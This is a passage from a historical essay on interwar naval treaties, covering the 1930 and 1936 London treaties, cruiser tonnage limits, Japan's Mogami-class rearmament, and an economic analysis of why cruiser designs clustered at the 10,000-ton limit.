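| Light cruisers (tons) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| All cruisers (tons) | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |

The heavy-cruiser limits for Britain and Japan matched the ships they already had or were building. Britain's thirteen ships of 10,000 tons and two of 8,400 add up to 146,800 tons. Japan's four ships of 7,100 tons and eight of 10,000 add up to 108,400. Japan's ships were heavier than these declared weights, so it was over its limit from the beginning, although only its own navy knew by how much.

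Britain and Japan therefore had no room for another heavy cruiser. The United States still had some to build, but 10,000 tons remained the natural target because it had no reason to make them smaller. Its 180,000 tons allowed exactly eighteen ships of that size, and the treaty also limited it to eighteen, so it could not use tonnage saved on one ship to build a nineteenth.

The light category, by contrast, limited total tonnage but not the number of ships, which gave navies a reason to build small that the 1922 treaty had lacked. But a light cruiser could still displace 10,000 tons, because the negotiators did not adopt the 7,500-ton maximum that Britain had wanted at Geneva.

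A navy could move some tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 per cent of the allowance it was adding to, but none into heavy cruisers. In an exchange of notes, the three governments also agreed that an old cruiser could be replaced only by one of the same sub-category. The notes made an exception for Britain's four *Hawkins*-class cruisers, which had supposedly determined the 1922 limit, and let Britain replace them with 6-inch ships. With their 7.5-inch guns, they counted as heavy cruisers and put Britain over its limit of fifteen. Hansard (1930) records that Britain could replace two of them in 1934 and 1935 and the others in 1936.

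The treaty also closed a gap in the reporting rules. Within a month of laying down or completing a cruiser, each government now had to tell the others the ship's standard displacement, main dimensions, draught and largest gun. There was still no inspection, so a government could report a false figure with no more risk of being caught than before.

One clause used a fixed rate of exchange in place of the yardstick. For each of its last three heavy cruisers, the United States could choose to build 15,166 tons of light cruisers instead. If it gave up all three, its total would come to 338,998 tons, two tons short of the British figure. After a year of arguing over the fighting value of guns, the governments evidently set the rate by spreading the original gap of 15,500 tons between the two totals over the three ships. The rate makes a ton of light cruiser worth about 0.66 of a ton of heavy cruiser.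 Jones's 0.96 would have given the United States only about 10,400 tons for each ship.

### The Reed-Matsudaira compromise

Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American figure, and the General Board wanted to hold Japan to 60. Senator David Reed, an American delegate, and Matsudaira Tsuneo, Japan's ambassador in London, settled the matter in long private conversations. Pratt knew about the conversations but could not tell the other naval advisers.

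Japan accepted 60 per cent of American heavy-cruiser tonnage. It received 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and an equal share, 52,700 tons, in submarines. In return for Japan's concession on heavy cruisers, the United States agreed to build its last three slowly:

| American heavy cruiser | Earliest start | Earliest completion |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteenth | 1933 | 1936 |
| Seventeenth | 1934 | 1937 |
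| Eighteenth | 1935 | 1938 |

Until the sixteenth ship was ready, the United States could have no more than 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers in service. Japan's 108,400 tons was 72 per cent of that, and would still be 68 per cent of the American total with sixteen ships. Japan therefore accepted 60 per cent in the treaty but would have about 70 per cent until it expired, and the Americans could tell the Senate that they had conceded only the timing of their own ships.

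Pratt thought the delay made no difference, because Congress would not have funded the ships any sooner. If he was right, the long dispute over whether the US Navy should have 21 or 18 heavy cruisers was about ships it would not have had before the next conference anyway. The dispute still mattered to Japan and the Dominions, because a higher American total would have given Japan a reason to order more heavy cruisers at once.

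### France and Italy stay out

Part III of the treaty, which contains all the tonnages for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, applied only to the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan. France still refused Italy's demand for equality. By February MacDonald and Stimson were ready to settle for a three-power agreement if they could not reconcile France and Italy, according to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

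France and Italy signed the rest of the treaty but, according to UK Parliament's *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (1930), ratified it only on 6 November 1936, eight weeks before it expired. Until then they remained under the 1922 rules and could build as many 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns as they liked.

Britain had the most reason to worry, since its route to the East ran through the Mediterranean. Under Article 21, a party to Part III that thought new building by an outside power threatened its security could notify the others and increase its own tonnage. The others could then increase theirs in proportion. A French or Italian programme could therefore have raised the limits for Japan and the United States as well.

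### Ratification

Hoover sent the treaty to the Senate on 1 May 1930. The Foreign Relations and Naval Affairs committees both held hearings, and the Naval Affairs testimony ran to some 1,500 pages, according to the U.S. Senate. All ten members of the General Board testified against the treaty, as did Jones. Rear Admiral Henry Hough complained that the United States had given up the right to build the ships it needed, and had abandoned the 5:5:3 ratio without regaining the right to fortify its Pacific bases. Only four admirals spoke in favour, including Pratt, who did not want to put all his "eggs in one cruiser basket". Reed replied to the critics that the navy had barely begun to use the 8-inch cruisers it called indispensable.

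The Senate consented to the treaty on 21 July, on the understanding that there were no secret agreements. Opponents in Britain and the United States each thought their own side had lost. Churchill said Britain had formally accepted inferior sea power, while Senator Hiram Johnson believed the British could now destroy the entire American fleet.

The opposition in Japan was more dangerous. The chief of the naval general staff resigned over the treaty. In November 1930 a civilian nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, whose government had signed it, and Hamaguchi died the next year. Naval officers killed a later prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in 1932. Price seems to merge these two events when he writes that young naval officers assassinated the prime minister partly because he had supported the treaty.

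The United States, Japan and most of the Commonwealth deposited their ratifications in London on 27 October 1930. The treaty could not take effect until every Commonwealth member had ratified it, and the Irish Free State did so on 31 December.

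## 1930 to 1945: building under the new limits and after them

After the London Treaty, construction of 8-inch cruisers slowed sharply. The five navies had laid down 50 of them between 1922 and 1930. From 1931 to 1936 they laid down nine, seven of them American ships that the treaty allowed. Britain and Japan had filled their allowances and started none. France and Italy each began one in 1931 and then stopped, although the treaty did not limit their totals. Both had battleships to pay for. Italy began two battleships in 1934, and France responded with one in 1935, as Naval Gazing recounts.

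Germany joined the builders of heavy cruisers under a 1935 agreement with Britain, which allowed it 35 per cent of British naval strength. For heavy cruisers that came to 51,380 tons, enough for five ships of 10,000 tons, and Germany began five. It declared each at 10,000 tons, but the first, *Admiral Hipper*, displaced about 14,000. Only three of the five entered service.

### Large cruisers with 6-inch guns

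Japan was the first to use the room that the London Treaty had left for large cruisers with guns of up to 6.1 inches.

The Japanese navy could build 50,955 tons of new light cruisers by the end of 1936, according to Navypedia's *Mogami light / heavy cruisers*. That was enough for five ships of 10,000 tons, but the naval staff preferred six smaller ones, four of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, which left 55 tons unused. The limit on total tonnage thus made the ships smaller on paper without reducing what the staff wanted from them. The first four, the *Mogami* class, were to have fifteen 6.1-inch guns, twelve torpedo tubes, a speed of 37 knots and magazines protected against 8-inch shells. By 1931 the design had reached 9,500 tons.

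In 1935 British naval intelligence showed the *Mogami* class's declared displacement to the Director of Naval Construction. He replied that the Japanese must be lying or building their ships out of cardboard. Both were partly true. In March 1934 a top-heavy Japanese torpedo boat had capsized, and the Japanese navy had cut down *Mogami*'s upper works as a precaution. On trials, the hull bent in slight seas. A typhoon then damaged *Mogami* and its sister *Mikuma* so badly that the navy stopped work on the other two ships of the class. It replaced many of the welds with rivets, strengthened the hulls and added bulges along the sides for stability. These changes brought the standard displacement to 11,200 tons.

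Under the 1922 treaty, a navy that understated a cruiser's weight could build a bigger ship, and under a limit on total tonnage it could also build more ships. Japan's allowance would have covered five of these cruisers at 9,500 tons each, but only four at 11,200.

The United States and Britain responded with large 6-inch cruisers of their own:

| Class | First keel | First ship in service | Main guns | Declared standard tons | Actual standard tons |
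|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mogami* (Japan, 4 ships) | October 1931 | July 1935 | Fifteen 6.1-inch | 8,500 | 9,500 as designed; 11,200 after repairs |
| *Brooklyn* (United States, 9 ships) | May 1934 | September 1937 | Fifteen 6-inch | 10,000 | 9,767 |
| Town (Britain, 10 ships) | Late 1934 | March 1937 | Twelve 6-inch | 9,100 to 10,000 | 9,100 to about 10,500 |

The United States used almost all of its allowance. The ten *Omaha*-class cruisers took up 70,500 of the 143,500 tons that the treaty allowed. That left 73,000 tons, enough for seven 10,000-ton ships, and the navy ordered seven in 1933 and 1934. The General Board had not wanted 6-inch guns on so large a ship, but the treaty allowed no more 8-inch cruisers.

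The resulting ship, *Brooklyn*, was a light cruiser in name only. It weighed within 200 tons of the heavy cruiser *New Orleans* and had the same 5-inch belt. By Admiral Pratt's figures, its fifteen guns could fire 13,500 pounds of shell a minute, twice as much as the nine 8-inch guns of *New Orleans*. The 8-inch gun still had greater range and penetration.

France was also free to build large 6-inch cruisers but didn't. Its six *La Galissonnière*-class cruisers displaced 7,600 tons and carried nine 6-inch guns. The three navies that built large 6-inch cruisers all had to plan for a war in the Pacific.

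### Why Britain also built small cruisers

Britain had hoped other navies would settle for light cruisers of 6,000 to 8,000 tons, and it began by building such ships itself. *Leander*, laid down in 1930, displaced about 7,000 tons and carried eight 6-inch guns. Britain built five ships of the class and three of a modified design that later went to the Australian navy. The four *Arethusa*-class cruisers, laid down from 1933 onward, displaced about 5,200 tons and carried six guns.

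Britain now had a legal reason to build small as well as a financial one. The Admiralty had lowered its requirement to 50 cruisers, of which 15 were heavy, so it needed to fit 35 light cruisers within 192,200 tons, an average of just under 5,500 tons each. The treaty, reproduced by NavWeaps, also let Britain complete no more than 91,000 tons of replacement cruisers before the end of 1936.

| Size of each light cruiser (tons) | Ships within 192,200 tons | Total with 15 heavy cruisers | Ships within 91,000 tons |
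|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 19 | 34 | 9 |
| 7,000 | 27 | 42 | 13 |
| 5,200 | 36 | 51 | 17 |

Only the smallest of the three sizes would have given Britain 50 cruisers. If all 35 light cruisers had been new, at most five could have been *Leander*s, and the other thirty would have had to be *Arethusa*s. Britain could build a higher proportion of larger ships for a time because many of its wartime cruisers were still in service and displaced only 4,000 to 5,000 tons. Each time it scrapped one of these and built a *Leander*, the average displacement went up.

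Britain could build more cruisers within its tonnage limit if they were small, but a small cruiser was no match for a Japanese one with fifteen guns. The Admiralty turned to the larger Town class after learning of *Mogami*, although each Town-class ship used as much tonnage as one and three-quarter *Arethusa*s.

Britain finished the eight *Leander*-type cruisers and three *Arethusa*s before the end of 1936, about 71,600 tons in all. The first two Town-class ships would have raised the total to 89,800 tons, just under the 91,000-ton limit, but they entered service in March 1937, after the limit had expired.

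### Mogami's 8-inch guns

In 1939 and 1940 Japan replaced the five triple 6.1-inch turrets on each *Mogami*-class cruiser with five twin 8-inch turrets. It had already redesigned the last two of the six ships originally planned, which became the *Tone* class, and finished them with 8-inch guns. Japan therefore went from 12 heavy cruisers to 18, as many as the United States had, without openly laying down another heavy cruiser.

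This looks like a breakout, a quick move past a limit by a party that has prepared for it while appearing to comply. There is good evidence that Japan prepared. According to NavWeaps, the naval staff's 1930 requirements were for triple 6.1-inch turrets that the navy could replace with twin 8-inch ones if the treaty ended or an emergency arose. Navypedia also dates this request to the design stage, but the two sites may rely on the same histories, so they may not be independent evidence.

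The ships were poorly prepared for the change. The triple turret turned on a wider ring of rollers than the twin 8-inch turret needed, so the navy had to enlarge the new turrets to fit. The 8-inch guns were also more than two feet longer. When the second turret pointed straight ahead, its crew had to keep the guns raised to at least 12 degrees to clear the turret in front. But the guns loaded at 5 degrees, so the crew could not reload until they turned the turret to one side. NavWeaps concludes that the designers either put little effort into the requirement or could not meet it within such a tight weight limit.

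The navy probably planned the change from the start, but as an option whose details it left to later engineers. It doesn't seem to have kept spare guns in stock. When it rearmed two older cruisers in the 1930s, production of the new 8-inch gun was running late, so it rebored used guns from other ships.

Work on the new turrets did not begin until January 1939, two years after Japan's treaty obligations ended on 31 December 1936, so Japan was by then free to fit whatever guns it liked. Japan did clearly break the treaty while it still applied, by failing to report a ship's true displacement.

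Planning for the end of a limit was not unusual. The 1936 treaty lowered the limit on battleship guns to 14 inches, but let it go back up to 16 if Japan or Italy refused to accept it. The US Navy designed its two *North Carolina*-class battleships to take either size, and gave them 16-inch guns when Japan refused. The Americans were using a published clause in the treaty, unlike Japan, which kept its plan secret.

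The new guns improved the *Mogami* class less than you would expect from the change of category. The Japanese 6.1-inch gun fired only about five rounds a minute, according to NavWeaps' page on that gun, compared with Pratt's figure of nine for an American 6-inch gun.

| | Fifteen 6.1-inch guns | Ten 8-inch guns |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of one shell (pounds) | 123 | 277 |
| Rounds per gun per minute | 5 | 3 to 4 |
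| Weight of fire per minute (pounds) | About 9,200 | About 8,300 to 11,100 |
| Side armour pierced | 4.2 inches at 16,400 yards | 4.7 inches at 19,700 yards |
| Maximum range (yards) | 29,965 | 32,150 |

The 8-inch guns could pierce thicker armour from further away, but they were less accurate at first. In August 1938 *Mikuma*'s 6.1-inch salvos landed in a tighter group than those of Japan's 8-inch cruisers. Japan reused some of the old 6.1-inch triple turrets on its *Yamato*-class battleships.

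American intelligence had learned of the change by October 1942, when the Division of Naval Intelligence's identification sheet *Mogami Class* listed the ships with ten 8-inch guns. The sheet gave their official displacement as 8,500 tons and their estimated displacement as 14,000, when the true standard figure was between 12,000 and 12,400. It still listed their 24-inch torpedo tubes as 21-inch.

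### The 1936 treaty

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty at the end of 1936. When a new conference opened in London in December 1935, the Japanese delegates asked for equality with Britain and the United States in cruisers and smaller ships, and for the abolition of battleships and aircraft carriers. Britain and the United States refused to change the ratio, and Japan walked out on 15 January 1936. The United States, France and the British Empire signed the Second London Treaty on 25 March without Italy, which was under League of Nations sanctions for invading Abyssinia.

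Without Japan, the other powers gave up on limiting total tonnage and went back to limiting only the size of each cruiser, as in 1922, but at a lower figure. Until 1943 they could not lay down any cruiser with guns above 6.1 inches or a displacement above 8,000 tons. The terms are in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

Britain had wanted a lower limit since Geneva, where it proposed 7,500 tons. The Ashburton Guardian's *Smaller Cruisers* (1936) reported from London in February that the lower limit might save £300,000 on each new British ship, and that the Admiralty had always considered 10,000 tons excessive.

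Because the treaty dropped the totals for both cruisers and battleships, a government could have built as many 12,000-ton cruisers as it wanted by calling them capital ships. The negotiators closed this loophole by prohibiting, until 1943, new capital ships of less than 17,500 tons or with main guns of less than 10 inches. Signatories therefore could not build any new cruiser or battleship between 8,000 and 17,500 tons.

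The number of cruisers a navy built still mattered, because a government that thought another power was building too many light cruisers, or any cruisers outside the rules, could notify its partners and go back to building ships of 10,000 tons, with 8-inch guns if it wished. Its partners could then do the same. Each government judged its own security needs, so this was a weak substitute for a limit on total numbers, but it gave each navy some reason not to alarm the others.

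The reporting rules were much stricter than those of 1930. Each government had to tell the others a new ship's displacement, speed, horsepower and armament at least four months before laying the keel. It also had to give four months' notice of any refit that would move a finished ship from one category to another. If Japan had signed, it would have had to give this notice for a change like *Mogami*'s.

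The treaty was due to take effect on 1 January 1937, and it did not apply to ships already begun. The US Navy laid down *Helena* on 9 December 1936 and *St. Louis* the next day, the last two ships of the *Brooklyn* type. Britain laid down *Belfast* on 10 December and *Edinburgh* on 30 December. All four were nominally 10,000-ton ships. The Admiralty wanted two more ships of that size before the limit was lowered, even though it may have thought them too large.

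Britain then designed its next large cruisers to the new figure. The Crown Colony class, begun in 1938, had a nominal displacement of 8,000 tons and carried twelve 6-inch guns, the same number as the Town class, which displaced at least 1,100 tons more. The first ships actually displaced about 8,500 tons. Britain also built the smaller *Dido* class, which displaced roughly 5,600 tons and carried 5.25-inch guns for use against both aircraft and ships. The US Navy did not build an 8,000-ton cruiser. Its *Atlanta* class, begun in 1940, displaced under 7,000 tons and carried 5-inch guns.

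### After the limits

The battleship limits broke down first. According to Patterson in *Book Reviews*, the United States used the treaty's escape clause against Japan in March 1937, and the battleship displacement limit rose in June 1938. The 8,000-ton cruiser limit lasted until September 1939, when war allowed the signatories to suspend their obligations.

American cruisers then grew quickly. The *Cleveland* class, begun in 1940, had one fewer triple turret than *Brooklyn*, but a typical ship displaced 11,744 tons, about 2,000 tons more. The *Baltimore* class, begun in May 1941, was the first American heavy cruiser designed without a treaty limit on its weight.

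| | *New Orleans* (in service 1934) | *Baltimore* (in service 1943) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard displacement (tons) | 9,950 | About 14,000 |
| 8-inch guns | 9 | 9 |
| 5-inch guns | 8 | 12 |
| Speed (knots) | 32.7 | 33 |
| Belt (inches) | 5 | 6 |

The navy used the extra 4,000 tons for a longer and steadier hull, somewhat thicker armour and many more anti-aircraft guns. It added no 8-inch guns and gained almost no speed. Some of the growth came from wartime experience, since no one in 1930 had expected a cruiser to need dozens of light guns against aircraft. The *Des Moines* class, finished after the war, reached about 17,000 tons and still had nine 8-inch guns.

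The United States also built two *Alaska*-class ships of nearly 30,000 tons with 12-inch guns, intended largely to hunt heavy cruisers. The 1931 U.S. Naval Institute article had predicted that treaty cruisers would lead navies to ask for such a ship.

No other country built heavy cruisers on this scale. Britain never finished another 8-inch cruiser after *Exeter*. Japan laid down *Ibuki*, based on the *Mogami* design, in April 1942, but began converting it to an aircraft carrier the next year and never finished it.

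### The ships in action

The first major test was a battle off the River Plate in South America on 13 December 1939. *Exeter* and two *Leander*-class cruisers, *Ajax* and *Achilles*, met the German raider *Admiral Graf Spee*, which had six 11-inch guns. *Graf Spee* knocked out all of *Exeter*'s turrets, but the two smaller ships kept up the attack, and the German captain took his damaged ship into Montevideo and scuttled it four days later. None of the three cruisers would have had much hope of beating *Graf Spee* alone. The battle supported the British argument for having many cruisers, although it also showed how easily heavy shells could wreck one.

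Treaty cruisers had no chance against battleships, even with the extra armour of Italy's overweight *Zara* class. No cruiser's armour belt could stop a 15-inch shell at close range. In March 1941, off Cape Matapan in Greece, British battleships with 15-inch guns caught *Zara* and *Fiume* at night at less than 4,000 yards and destroyed both within minutes.

In night fighting, surprise and torpedoes mattered more than tonnage. On 9 August 1942, off Savo Island in the Solomons, a Japanese force with five heavy cruisers sank the Australian *Canberra* and the American *Astoria*, *Quincy* and *Vincennes* without losing a ship in the battle. The three American ships were of the well-armoured *New Orleans* class, while four of the five Japanese heavy cruisers were of the smaller *Furutaka* type. The American cruisers no longer carried torpedoes.

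Earlier that year, the rearmed *Mogami* and *Mikuma* helped to sink the Australian *Perth*, of the modified *Leander* type, and the American heavy cruiser *Houston* in the Sunda Strait. The battle provides little evidence of how effective the Japanese cruisers' new guns were, since both Allied ships were short of ammunition and Japanese torpedoes did much of the damage.

The clearest contest between 6-inch and 8-inch cruisers took place in the Arctic on 31 December 1942. *Sheffield*, of the Town class, and *Jamaica*, of the Crown Colony class, surprised *Admiral Hipper* in the half-light while it was attacking a convoy. They hit it three times before it could reply effectively, and the Germans withdrew. Pratt had wanted 6-inch guns for these conditions.

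The designers of the 1920s had barely considered the danger from aircraft. In April 1942 Japanese carrier aircraft sank the British treaty cruisers *Cornwall* and *Dorsetshire* within about twenty minutes. American aircraft sank *Mikuma* at Midway in June and contributed to the loss of its three sister ships in 1944.

Ships built to a tight weight limit were hard to modify. Hobbs's review of John Jordan's *Warships after London* explains that the 1930 totals had encouraged small, densely packed designs. Navies then had to add radar, better gun controls and many more anti-aircraft guns to ships already close to the limits of their stability. Britain made room on several Town and Crown Colony cruisers by removing one of their four triple turrets.

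## Did the limit cause the convergence, and what did it prevent?

Of the 50 cruisers with 8-inch guns that the five navies laid down between 1922 and 1930, 44 were nominally 10,000-ton ships. A legal maximum can produce a cluster like this by stopping navies from building the larger ships they wanted, which saves them money, or by leading navies to build larger ships than they otherwise would have, which costs them money. Both may have happened, in different navies.

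The ships alone can't show whether the limit held cruisers down or pulled them up, because a navy that wanted larger cruisers and one that wanted smaller cruisers would have built much the same ship if both moved to 10,000 tons. Evidence that the limit held cruisers down would be plans for larger ships from before the treaty, designs that a navy dropped as too heavy, ships secretly over the limit, and growth after the limit ended. The best evidence that it pulled them up would be a navy that planned small cruisers before the treaty and ordered large ones soon afterwards, with no other reason for the change.

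In June 1927 a New Zealand newspaper, the Dunstan Times, printed two claims about the limit's effect in one article, *New Cruisers*. Earl Jellicoe complained that the limit had enforced a 10,000-ton standard. Archibald Hurd of the London Telegraph thought it obvious that the new cruisers would have been even larger without the treaty.

### The case that the treaty created the type

Leo Marriott's 2005 book *Treaty Cruisers* is subtitled "The First International Warship Building Competition". In his review for the Australian Naval Institute, Greg Swinden writes that the treaty in some respects created its own naval arms race. *Time* made a similar point in 1927, blaming the new "super-cruiser" on a treaty that limited the size of cruisers but not their number.

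A week after the Geneva conference failed, William Bridgeman, the head of the British Admiralty, said in a speech that the maximum tonnage and calibre had immediately tended to become the standard, according to the Hawera Star's *Much Useful Work* (1927). He mostly blamed the 8-inch gun, which he said was so superior to the 6-inch that it was "a direct incitement to all countries to go in for the maximum".

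Bridgeman is a less reliable witness on where the limit came from. According to the newspaper report *Whose Limits?*, he told reporters in July 1927 that Britain had never favoured the 10,000-ton cruiser and had accepted it at Washington against its will. But Churchill had told the British delegation to insist on a free hand below about 10,000 tons, and the naval staff had asked for a cruiser of that size. When a reporter asked whether Britain would scrap its own 10,000-ton ships if the Americans accepted a maximum of 7,500 tons, Bridgeman said he would wait until someone seriously proposed it.

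According to the 1931 U.S. Naval Institute article, navies had been concentrating on battlecruisers and fast light cruisers with 6-inch guns until the conference broke the trend. This is right about the *Omaha* class, but the article also includes Britain's County class in the earlier trend, even though those ships carried 8-inch guns and Britain laid down the first of them in 1924, after the conference.

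Japan provides much better evidence. In the summer of 1921, about half a year before the treaty, Captain Hiraga Yuzuru of the Japanese navy's technical department drew up a 7,500-ton scout cruiser, according to Navypedia's page on the *Furutaka* class. When *Furutaka* appeared in 1926, the London Daily News's naval correspondent called the class much smaller and cheaper than the treaty ships but extremely formidable, according to the Press Association cable *Japanese Cruisers*. Japan had therefore found a way to put six 8-inch guns on a 7,100-ton ship, yet within five months of signing the treaty its programme included four 10,000-ton cruisers.

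Japan could have been reacting to American plans for ships of that size rather than to the treaty. But the American government had refused to pay for them in 1921, and Congress did not authorise any until 1924.

Germany offers a rough comparison. The Treaty of Versailles also limited its new armoured ships to 10,000 tons but allowed heavier guns, and Germany built the "pocket battleships", nominally of 10,000 tons, with 11-inch guns. Hall calls them the ultimate example of a treaty-evading cruiser. The Germans were replacing battleships, so they might have wanted heavy guns anyway, but under both treaties designers used the tonnage and calibre they were allowed.

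### The case that large cruisers were coming anyway

The historian Norman Friedman concludes from the American and French plans of 1920 that cruisers "were tending towards 10,000 tons" before any conference met (*British Cruisers*, quoted in *AHC/WI*). In 1917 the German navy considered a 12,000-ton cruiser for foreign service, but the Kaiser thought it too small and recommended 14,000 tons.

Frederic Dreyer, the British officer who preferred a 7,500-ton cruiser, would not go lower because no other country was now advocating anything smaller. The Admiralty's Director of Plans objected that existing Japanese cruisers were much smaller, but Dreyer was worried about future ships. So at least one navy was already basing the minimum size of its cruisers on its rivals' plans, without a treaty maximum to aim at.

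Some historians trace the type to Britain's *Hawkins* class of the First World War. Lambert (2025) says in *The British Hawkins Class Cruisers* that these ships started a standard cruiser type and influenced the later 10,000-ton designs, including the County class, but did not create the limit.

The American drawings are the most detailed evidence. Shipscribe's *Cruiser Preliminary Design Drawings* lists three sketches from October 1919 for a 10,000-ton ship with seven or eight 8-inch guns. It lists nine more from January to March 1921 for ships of 8,250 to 12,000 tons, seven of them above 10,000. The General Board saw five of the nine that March, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command.

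The treaty limit seems to have been near the top of the range that the US Navy was considering in 1921. The tonnages in the navy's nine sketches from that year can't be compared directly with the limit, because standard displacement did not exist yet and the sketches use some other measure of weight. Seven sketches for the treaty cruiser, from around January 1925, all give exactly 11,410 tons, which was probably the designers' own equivalent of 10,000 standard tons. If so, eight of the nine 1921 sketches would have fitted within the treaty. Only the 12,000-ton ship would have been too heavy, at about 10,500 standard tons.

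The limit did reduce what the navy tried to put into each ship. A sketch design from November 1923 met all the General Board's requirements, with twelve 8-inch guns and a top speed of 34 knots, by giving up nearly all its armour. According to Shipscribe, it was still too heavy and too expensive. *Pensacola* had ten guns and was 1.5 knots slower.

Sketches are weak evidence of what a government will buy, though. In 1915 the same bureau drew 31 designs for scout cruisers, all but two of them above 10,000 tons. The largest were 32,000-ton ships with eight 14-inch guns. The navy then ordered the *Omaha* class, of about 7,000 tons.

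Hurd relied on older ships. Before the war Britain had 38 large cruisers that displaced more than 11,000 tons on average. The biggest displaced 14,600 tons, and many carried 9.2-inch guns, which the treaty would have prohibited. But these were armoured cruisers, which navies had stopped ordering years before 1921. The British naval staff's request for a ship of up to 15,000 tons with 10-inch guns supports his claim better.

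### The five navies compared

The limit did not affect every navy in the same way.

| | Plans before the treaty | First 8-inch cruisers after it | Likely effect of the limit on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 10,000 tons, but no money | *Pensacola*, 9,100 tons | Small |
| Japan | 7,000 to 7,500 tons | *Furutaka*, then *Myoko* at a nominal 10,000 | Pulled up |
| Britain | Dreyer 7,500 tons; other staff officers 10,000 to 15,000 | *Kent*, just under 10,000 tons | Up from Dreyer's figure, down from the others' |
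| France | One admiral wanted 10,000 tons; no orders | *Duquesne*, about 10,000 tons | Probably pulled up |
| Italy | Unclear | *Trento*, about 10,300 tons | Unclear; Italy was competing with France |

France probably built larger cruisers than it would have without the limit, because the *Duguay-Trouin* class it authorised in 1922 was much smaller than the treaty allowed. It moved up to the limit two years later, when Britain and Japan were doing the same.

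The ban on new battleships also complicates the comparison, because it would have encouraged cruiser building whatever the size limit. Under an 8,000-ton limit, the navies might have competed just as hard to build 8,000-ton ships. The 10,000-ton limit therefore explains the size of the cruisers better than the number ordered.

### Bunching at a threshold

Economists call this kind of clustering bunching, and they have studied it mostly in tax records. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, distinguishes between kinks, thresholds where the rate on each further unit changes, and notches, where the total bill jumps.

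Suppose a country taxes income at 20 per cent up to 50,000 pounds and at 40 per cent above that. The change in rate at 50,000 is called a kink. Someone who earns 51,000 pays the higher rate only on the last 1,000, and so takes home 600 more than someone who earns 50,000. Some people will decide that the extra work isn't worth it, but nobody takes home less by crossing the threshold.

Suppose instead that anyone who earns more than 50,000 pays 25 per cent on their whole income. This is a notch. A person on 50,000 keeps 40,000, while a person on 51,000 keeps only 38,250. Take-home pay does not return to 40,000 until income reaches 53,333, so it makes no sense to earn anything in between. Economists call this range of incomes the dominated region.

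Real incomes bunch less sharply, because few people can choose exactly what they earn. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that allows for this and reproduces the patterns in real data, where incomes are spread around a kink and are scarcer, but not absent, just above a notch.

The 10,000-ton limit was a notch, so a cruiser one ton over it used up 10,001 tons of a navy's battleship allowance. If the limit had been a kink, only the tonnage above 10,000 would have counted. An 11,500-ton *Zara* would then have used less than 1 per cent of Italy's allowance instead of 6.6 per cent, and Italy would have had less reason to lie about the ship's weight.

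Declared tonnages clustered very closely around 10,000, but true tonnages ranged from 9,100 to more than 11,700 because the Americans overestimated how heavy their ships would be, the Japanese underestimated it, and the Italians deliberately exceeded the limit.

Bunching theory alone explains only how a limit holds choices down. A penalty on earning more than 50,000 gives people who wanted to earn more a reason to stop there, but it gives someone who wanted to earn 40,000 no reason to move up. Pulling choices up to the limit requires something else, such as a party whose choice depends on what it expects its rivals to choose.

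### An illustration with made-up numbers

A hypothetical navy would ideally build 7,500-ton cruisers. The penalty for building any other size is half the square of the difference in tons. If its rivals build the largest lawful ship and it does not, there is also a fixed penalty of 5,000,000 for being outclassed. Both penalties are in arbitrary units.

With a limit of 10,000 tons, matching the rivals costs:

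(10,000 − 7,500)² / 2 = 3,125,000

This is less than 5,000,000, so the navy builds up to the limit. With a limit of 12,000 tons, matching costs:

(12,000 − 7,500)² / 2 = 10,125,000

Being outclassed is now the smaller penalty, so the navy builds the 7,500-ton ship it originally wanted. The switch comes where the two penalties are equal, at 7,500 + √10,000,000, or about 10,660 tons.

| Limit (tons) | Cost of matching | Cost of staying at 7,500 tons | Ship the navy builds (tons) |
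|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 125,000 | 5,000,000 | 8,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,125,000 | 5,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 12,000 | 10,125,000 | 5,000,000 | 7,500 |

A limit pulls a navy upward only when it lies above what the navy wants but close enough to be worth reaching.

Now suppose the first navy has a rival that would prefer to build 12,000-ton cruisers. If the treaty lowers the limit from 12,000 tons to 10,000, the rival's ships shrink by 2,000 tons, but the first navy's grow by 2,500. So a stricter limit can make some ships larger. Lowering the limit again, to 8,000 tons, shrinks both navies' ships.

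The least realistic part of the example is the fixed penalty for being outclassed. A ship slightly weaker than its opponent is in less danger than one that is much weaker, so a real navy might choose a size in between, as Britain did with *York* and *Exeter*. The example also assumes that rivals build to the limit. If two navies both preferred 7,500 tons and trusted each other to stay there, they could do so under a 10,000-ton limit without either being outclassed.

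Banks provide some evidence that a maximum can attract parties it does not restrict. In the 1980s, most American credit card issuers faced a state ceiling on interest rates. Knittel and Stango's *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (2003) separated the banks that would have charged more without the ceiling from those that would not, and found that in the early 1980s many banks in the second group matched the ceiling anyway. The ceiling was a focal point, a rate that each bank could expect the others to choose, and it let them keep rates high without an agreement. The working paper of the same title adds that well over half of the issuers matched their ceiling, and that this kind of collusion was less likely where the ceiling was higher.

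That last result resembles the switch at 10,660 tons. But the banks all profited from high rates, while navies that all built large cruisers spent more and were no safer from one another. The study supports the idea that distance from the limit matters, but it is otherwise only an analogy.

### What the limit prevented

The limit kept the battleship ban from collapsing. Without a maximum size for cruisers, a navy could have built a 25,000-ton ship with 12-inch guns and called it a cruiser, so the negotiators had to set some limit. The powers that signed the 1936 treaty prohibited everything between 8,000 and 17,500 tons to guard against the same danger.

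It's much harder to show that the limit reduced the number of cruisers. Hurd denied there was any race, and pointed out that the main naval powers had 289 cruisers built or building in 1914 but only 185 built, building or projected in 1926. More than half of the fall came from Germany and Austria-Hungary, which had lost the war. Over the same period the Japanese and American totals rose by 28.

Hall concludes that the treaties failed to end competition in the quality of ships but slowed technical change, because navies ordered fewer ships, had less money for research and could not make their ships larger. He writes that a battleship, cruiser or submarine launched in 1937 was not radically different from one completed fifteen years earlier, and that this was not true of any other peacetime period of that length in the previous century.

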